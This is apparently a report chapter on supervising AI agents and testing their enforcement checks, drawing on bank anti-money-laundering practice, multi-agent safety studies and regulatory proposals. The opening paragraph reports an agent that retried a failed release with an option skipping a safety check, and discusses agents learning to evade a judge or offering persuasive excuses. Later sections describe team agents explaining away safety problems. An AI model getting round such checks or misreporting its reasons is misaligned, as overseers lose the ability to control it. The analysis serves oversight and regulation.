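That model was a tester, not the agent under supervision, but a company that trained its agent to avoid a judge's objections would create a similar incentive. Agents can also get around a check without such training. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a software release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Companies have one advantage over banks, since they can give an agent thousands of trial tasks before it does any real work.

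Punishment is harder to carry over to AI agents. A trader who evades a limit may lose her job, and investigators can ask her why she did it. An agent can answer questions too, but it may give a persuasive excuse, which is why Anthropic hides such explanations from its judge. The company pays any fine. Joshi and colleagues describe how a company can lose track of who is responsible, because one team owns the model, another the computer systems and a third the policy, while the agent's freedom to act grows in small steps that nobody formally approves.

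Still, punishment may not be necessary. Higher fines made little difference to water use in Fresno, and agents in the ActPlane tests nearly always complied once they received a refusal with an explanation of the rule. Those tests show that agents correct themselves during a task, but not whether they will behave differently in the next one.

### Why teams of agents check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents sharing a task often don't catch each other's mistakes. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They repeated the tests with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

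In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even a perfect choice would therefore cost

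(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, so they had to choose between them. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another.

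The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. They were also less likely to fix the problems they did discover. Some agents explained a problem away or left it to a colleague because it lay outside their part of the work. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that many failures come after a model has identified the problem. People also leave problems to colleagues, like the TD Bank executive who thought that others were receiving the same reports.

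Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task but only 16 percent in the news task. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so even the higher figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

The researchers then tried to fix the teams. This table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

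| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, and was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. The project manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. The lead made testing and repairs more common, while the specification seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

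Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. In ten further tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams running Claude Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent, and that adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' score above the single agent's. The gaps on these tasks were smaller for the other models. On the news task, one model's team still scored 8 points below the single agent even with the best arrangement. A company that plans to use a team of agents therefore has to test the team on the work it will do, even if each agent has passed its tests alone.

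## Testing the enforcer, correcting its errors and relying on it in law

A company that tests its agents should also test the checks that supervise them. False alarms are fairly easy to count, because somebody reviews the alert or complains about the blocked action. A missed violation produces no alert and usually no complaint, so the company has to search for missed violations to count them.

### Estimating misses

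The most direct way to test an enforcement system is to plant violations and count how many it catches. The FCA did this when it tested firms' screening software with names from the UK sanctions list. Suppose a company inserts 50 forbidden actions, all aimed at dummy accounts, into its agents' normal traffic, and the gateway stops 47. The catch rate is 94 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 83 to 99 percent. The result also applies only to violations like the planted ones, so it doesn't cover kinds the testers didn't think of.

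Another method compares two systems that look for the same thing, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. Say one system finds 80 violations, another finds 60, and 40 are on both lists. The first system caught 40 of the other's 60, or two-thirds. If it catches two-thirds of all violations, the total is

80 × 60 ÷ 40 = 120.

Together the systems found 100 different violations, so both missed about 20 of the estimated 120. This estimate assumes that the systems miss violations independently, but two systems in the same bank often read the same data. If another 100 violations were in payments that neither system receives, the estimate would still be 120, while the true total would be 220.

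The remaining method is to investigate people the system did not flag. Banks usually do this just below their thresholds, and Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes using statistical models to decide how far below to look. A bank can also draw a random sample from everyone it hasn't flagged. If a share *p* of those customers are launderers, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none is

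(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

For *p* = 1 percent, this probability is 4.9 percent. A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1 percent, but it doesn't show how far below. One percent of a million unflagged customers is 10,000 people.

| Unflagged customers investigated, all innocent | Highest plausible rate of launderers | Possible misses per million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
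| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 200 |

The bank in the earlier example missed 200 launderers among some 979,000 unflagged customers. A sample of 300 of those customers would have had a 94 percent chance of including none of the launderers. Investigating 15,000 customers at half an hour each would take 7,500 hours, nearly three-quarters of the time the bank spends on its alerts. The table assumes that investigators recognise every launderer they examine. If they recognise only half, the number of possible misses doubles.

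Banks can learn more from a small sample by drawing it from customers just below a threshold. If a bank checks 300 customers from a group of 5,000 and finds no launderers, the group probably contains at most about 50, but the bank learns nothing about customers outside it.

AI agents are easier to sample than bank customers because the gateway logs every action it allows. A company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day could review 300 of them in two and a half hours. Even if all 300 were fine, there could still be up to 1,000 violations a day. Random sampling therefore suits common faults, while planted cases are a better use of the time for rare and dangerous ones.

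The measures banks normally use don't count misses. The Wolfsberg Group lists the number of alerts and cases, the types of warning sign covered, and the share of alerts that lead to a report. Supervisors also expect banks that change their scenarios to check that the new ones would still flag every customer they previously reported. This check includes only violations that the old system found. The Wolfsberg Group also complains that the check keeps the number of alerts too high.

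US examiners test below the thresholds. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), regulators have taken action against banks that let the number of available staff determine the results of such tests.

### Who has to test, and who has to sign

US law requires banks to have their anti-money-laundering programmes tested by someone independent of the people who run them. New York's Part 504, in force since 2017, goes further by requiring banks with a state charter or licence to identify every source of data their monitoring needs, check that the data arrives complete, and test the system before and after it goes live. Each April, the board or a senior officer must certify that the bank complies. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates gives similar advice on testing, and its *Automated Transaction Monitoring* adds that the compliance officer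 or senior management should approve changes to the system.

The list of data sources that Part 504 requires should have exposed TD Bank's unmonitored payments. But Part 504 did not apply to the bank's US arm because it has a national charter.

The Market Access Rule requires a yearly certificate from the broker's chief executive. The SEC found that Knight Capital's certificate for 2012 was defective because it did not state that the firm's controls complied with the rule. Better wording would not have fixed Knight's router. A certificate gives a named executive a reason to ask for test results and makes it harder for that executive to claim ignorance later, but it can be no more reliable than the tests behind it.

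Banks also validate their statistical models. On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their main guidance on this, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends checking that a model's design makes sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it for declining performance. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and influential enough to get the model changed. Comparing outputs with outcomes works well for a model that predicts loan defaults but less well for one used to detect money laundering, because the bank rarely learns who was guilty.

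The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance also excludes software that applies fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank's agent makes refunds under a $200 limit and a language model judges doubtful cases, the guidance covers neither the agent nor the language model, because both are generative AI, nor the limit, because it is a fixed rule. The guidance still covers an older kind of statistical model that ranks money laundering alerts.

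*Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a technical reason for treating agents separately. Traditional validation assumes the bank knows a model's inputs and calculations when it registers the model, but an agent chooses its own steps as it goes. However, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) points out that leaving agents out creates a gap just as banks begin to use them with customers. An *American Banker* article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), makes the same complaint from the bankers' side.

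The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, named after the US government's new term for AI. It introduces a framework for examiners and suggests that controls should depend on the harm an agent could do rather than on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved it.

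Examiners may look at whether a bank has tested its controls, can reconstruct an agent's important actions from its records, and can suspend the agent or reverse the harm, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if a supplier's update or a new prompt can change its behaviour. The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, so ignoring it does not in itself break a rule. Still, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that in October US regulators were already asking banks how they limit, audit and shut down their agents.

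### What a wrongly flagged customer can do

None of these duties does much for a customer already harmed by a mistake. Suppose the student who received $8,000 really had sold her car, but the bank doubts it, files a report and closes her account. Because the report is secret, the bank may refuse to explain the closure. She could prove the sale with a contract if she knew the bank doubted it. In the UK, a bank can also enter a suspected money mule in a fraud database run by the non-profit Cifas. The entry can last six years and lead other banks to turn that person away.

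FCA figures released in 2023 show that UK banks closed just over 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received 3,858 complaints about account closures in 2023–24, 44 percent more than the year before. These figures don't give an error rate, because guilty customers sometimes complain and not every innocent customer does.

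For accounts opened since 28 April 2026, UK providers must generally give 90 days' notice of a closure and explain it. The rules make exceptions for suspected serious crime, so they may not help the student. The ombudsman is more useful to her, because it can confidentially examine evidence that the bank can't show her. A bank has good reason not to tell a customer everything about a report, since a real launderer would move the money, but someone outside the bank should still check the decision.

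### Citron on due process and Bamberger on hidden judgements

The legal scholar Danielle Citron made an influential case for stronger protection in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She wrote about US government agencies, which normally have to consult the public before they make a rule and give people notice and a hearing before they take away a benefit. Automation can weaken both protections. A programmer who translates a rule wrongly has in effect made a new rule without consulting anyone. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. The people harmed by such errors may receive a letter that doesn't explain which rule or fact decided their case, and a hearing may not correct the errors because officials tend to trust the computer.

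Citron wants systems to record the rules and facts behind each decision, and officials to explain how much they relied on the software. She also wants agencies to test their systems, let outsiders inspect the code, and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

US courts weigh the cost of a hearing against the benefit of avoiding mistakes. Citron argues that they should count everyone a programming error affects. Paying an expert $20,000 to find an error that deprived one person of her benefits looks extravagant, but if the same error affected 5,000 people, the cost is $4 each. After a successful appeal, an organisation should therefore reverse the decision and search for everyone else the faulty rule has harmed.

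Her legal argument doesn't transfer directly to private banks or to companies with AI agents, because the constitutional right to due process applies to the government. These businesses can still adopt her practical proposals. For example, a gateway can easily log which policy blocked a refund, and a shop can let a customer ask an employee to reconsider.

Kenneth Bamberger, another legal scholar, warns in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010) that companies' own software for managing risk and compliance contains many judgements about what to measure and how much risk is acceptable. Programmers and suppliers make these judgements, often without legal training. Managers and regulators then see a precise-looking score and may trust it too much. The green marks on a security dashboard are an example.

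One reply is that human judgement is hard to inspect too. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) notes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people. This reply works well for a short policy written in Cedar, which both people and solvers can check, but less well for a product whose supplier keeps its methods secret. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks may not receive the code, data or methods behind the models they buy.

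### Will compliance become almost free?

Some legal scholars want the law itself to use automated compliance. The most optimistic, Ohm (2025), predicts in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. He includes the cost of paperwork and related judgement, such as interpreting rules, assessing risks and writing reports, but not the cost of changing a product or giving up a banned activity.

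Ohm argues that compliance is mostly a simpler kind of legal work, and that language models already speed up legal work in experiments. He then reviews the EU's AI Act and finds that AI could do at least part of every task it requires. Much of the required work is writing documentation, summaries of data, and instructions for users. If he is right, opponents of a regulation could no longer argue that the paperwork is too expensive, and would have to argue that the rule itself is bad.

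He accepts that running AI systems costs money, that ambiguous rules are hard to automate, and that a rule requiring people to consult one another by definition can't be fully automated. He also accepts that cheap compliance might tempt lawmakers to write rules too complex for people to understand. Some sceptics think language models make too many errors. He replies that if they are right, his prediction is wrong but the case for regulating AI is stronger. That may be so, but regulation would then be expensive, which is the objection his argument was supposed to remove.

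Experience in finance gives some reason to doubt the prediction. Banks have used software for decades to search for suspicious payments, yet O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that financial crime compliance costs $61 billion a year in the US and Canada. The estimate comes from a company that sells compliance products, so it may be high. Cheaper searches produced more alerts, which people had to review. Language models may now take over much of that review, as Ohm would expect. In the FedRAMP pilot, cloud companies similarly submitted automated evidence faster than officials could judge it. Ohm's estimate would be more convincing if it included the cost of checking whether the automated work is right.

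### Regulation that waits for a tool

O'Keefe and Frazier also expect AI to do much of this work, but they think more of the cost will remain and are more concerned with timing. A rule that takes effect before the tools exist could burden small companies and slow useful research. They therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a regulation until software can do most of the work of complying with it.

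They intend this as a bargain in which people who want to regulate AI would agree to wait, and people who oppose regulation would commit to accepting it once the technology is ready. A fixed starting date could serve the same purpose, but nobody knows how fast AI will progress, so any date might be much too early or too late.

Their example is an imaginary law against exporting certain AI models without authorisation. The law would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that would greatly help someone without advanced training create a dangerous pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify such models. The system would have to wrongly flag at most 1 percent of the models that the law doesn't cover and miss at most 1 percent of those it does. It would also have to be available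 to every affected company for at most $10,000 per model and produce a summary that a person could review. All these numbers are placeholders.

An error limit of 1 percent sounds strict. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which the law covers 10, and the system makes exactly the errors allowed:

| | Covered by the law | Not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
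| Not flagged | 0.1 | 980.1 | 980.2 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Half of the roughly 20 flagged models are not covered by the law. The share of correct flags would rise to about 92 percent if the law covered 100 of the 1,000 models, and fall to 9 percent if it covered only one. The incorrect flags hardly matter as long as experts review each flagged model, and the required summary would help them. But if a flag alone stopped the export, half of the affected developers would be unable to export models that the law permits.

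The limit on misses would be harder to verify. By the same arithmetic as for the bank's sample, the Secretary would need to see the system flag about 300 covered models in a row to be reasonably confident that it misses no more than 1 percent, but only 10 exist in this example. Researchers could build more for the test, but that would mean making dangerous models. They would also need to know the right answer for each one, which at present takes slow and expensive work by human experts.

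A low error rate on ordinary models might not last, because developers could adjust a model until it passed, much as some bank customers keep their deposits under $10,000. Worse, O'Keefe and Frazier mention that someone could use the system's verdicts to train a model to be good at making pathogens.

O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge that it would be hard to define and measure how much a tool reduces costs. In a shorter account of the proposal, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), they admit that nothing in the sample text forces the Secretary to make the determination, so an administration that dislikes regulation could delay it for years. Lawmakers could add a deadline, but it might not hold. The Pentagon suspended its outside security assessments about four months before they were due to become mandatory.

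The most serious risk is that dangerous models are built before the compliance tool is ready. O'Keefe and Frazier think that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. This seems reasonable for paperwork but less so for their own example, because a model might be able to help make a pathogen well before anyone can measure that ability cheaply and to within 1 percent.

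FedRAMP is the most encouraging precedent because its pilots showed that the work was feasible before the new process opened to everyone. It could run the pilots safely because an older process was still available. By contrast, a trigger that delays a rule leaves no regulation in place until it is met, unless lawmakers provide a simpler interim rule.

### Safe harbours

Once suitable tools exist, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest rewarding companies that use them with a "safe harbour", or partial protection from enforcement. Inspectors might visit these companies less often, or courts might presume they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. In the strongest version, proper use of an approved tool would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care and would block negligence lawsuits. A company would lose the protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, and regulators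 would have to be confident the tool works in practice.

Under the FFIEC manual, banks that follow their own procedures and decide not to file a report already have a mild version of this protection, so their staff can close doubtful cases without fear.

Security scans of online shops show the risk of treating a certificate as conclusive evidence of care. In tests by Rahaman and colleagues, every scanning service certified a shop that still had serious flaws. If those certificates had been conclusive, customers whose card numbers leaked could not have sued the shop for negligence. A presumption of care that evidence could overturn would have given an honest shop some protection and left customers a remedy.

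O'Keefe and Frazier also want several approved suppliers, so that competition keeps prices down. But companies might then choose the most lenient supplier, as online shops can with their scanners. Regulators could reduce this risk by regularly testing every approved tool with planted violations and publishing the results.

### Treating AI as an expert agency

Caputo considers a step beyond compliance, in which AI systems help to make the rules for AI. He compares this to the way legislatures hand decisions to government agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Administrative law has dealt with that problem for a long time, and he draws five lessons from it:

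- Overseers can give an agency enough power to be useful without letting it set its own goals.
- Each delegation should have a limited purpose and a clear guiding principle, and people should keep some decisions, such as how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
- Overseers who can't judge a decision can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons.
- People affected by a decision should be able to comment on it, because they often know things the experts don't.
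- Relying on someone else's expertise is sometimes the right choice.

For example, an AI system might propose how capable a new model must be to need a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. Caputo describes his analysis as preliminary and says that administrative law fits many of AI's problems poorly. US courts are also rewriting parts of that law.

The Market Access Rule is good evidence that public comment is useful, because commenters' warnings about genuine repeat orders prompted the SEC to clarify how the check for duplicate orders should work. Programmers working alone, like those in the speed-limit experiment, don't get such warnings.

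The requirement to give true reasons is harder to apply because a language model can write a fluent explanation that is wrong, as OCBC found with its alerts. Caputo hopes that methods for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning will eventually reveal more about its reasons than courts can learn about an official's. For now, it is safer to require reasons that a person can check against the record, such as a cited transaction or rule, and to treat the rest with suspicion.

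### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that companies compete to regulate AI. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to do it directly, and that the usual substitute, standards written by industry experts, gives unelected people control over political questions such as what counts as unfair bias. They had to pay about $2,500 to read 14 AI standards from the international standards body ISO.

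Under their proposal, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, and every AI company must hire one of them. The regulators can develop their own methods, including AI that monitors other AI, and they compete on cost and convenience. Each must achieve the government's results to keep its licence, so they are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public. Officials would check whether a regulator achieves those results by auditing random samples or trying to defeat its safeguards. They might then have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

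Regulators might go easy on the companies that pay them. Hadfield and Clark name two disasters that followed weak oversight of private checkers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government supervision and were protected from liability for errors. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, the US aviation authority relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and had too little money to supervise it. The proposal would also be hard to carry out if only two or three companies developed a certain kind of AI, because so few companies could not support several competing regulators.

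Payment card security already works somewhat like this, since shops choose among competing scanning services that the card council approves and tests. The model could still work despite the flawed certificates in the 2019 study, but the supervisor's tests evidently have to be much tougher than the council's were.

The government also has to choose how to pay or punish the regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) models such a market as a mathematical game in which an outside government sets these incentives. A regulator that earns a bonus for each violation it finds gains nothing from persuading clients to comply, while one paid only through clients' fees may prefer not to find any violations.

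Measuring results is easier in some industries than in others. Car accidents are hard to hide, so officials could compare regulators by their clients' accident rates. For banks, Hadfield and Clark suggest auditing random transactions to find out how common money laundering is. If laundering made up 0.05 percent of transactions at one regulator's banks and 0.1 percent at another's, investigators would have to examine roughly 47,000 transactions from each group to detect the difference reliably. They also often couldn't tell which transactions were criminal.

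There should be no incidents to count for the risk that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, so Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts judge whether each licensed testing company's methods justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. The government would then be licensing these companies based on their methods, which takes technical expertise that the proposal assumes the government lacks.
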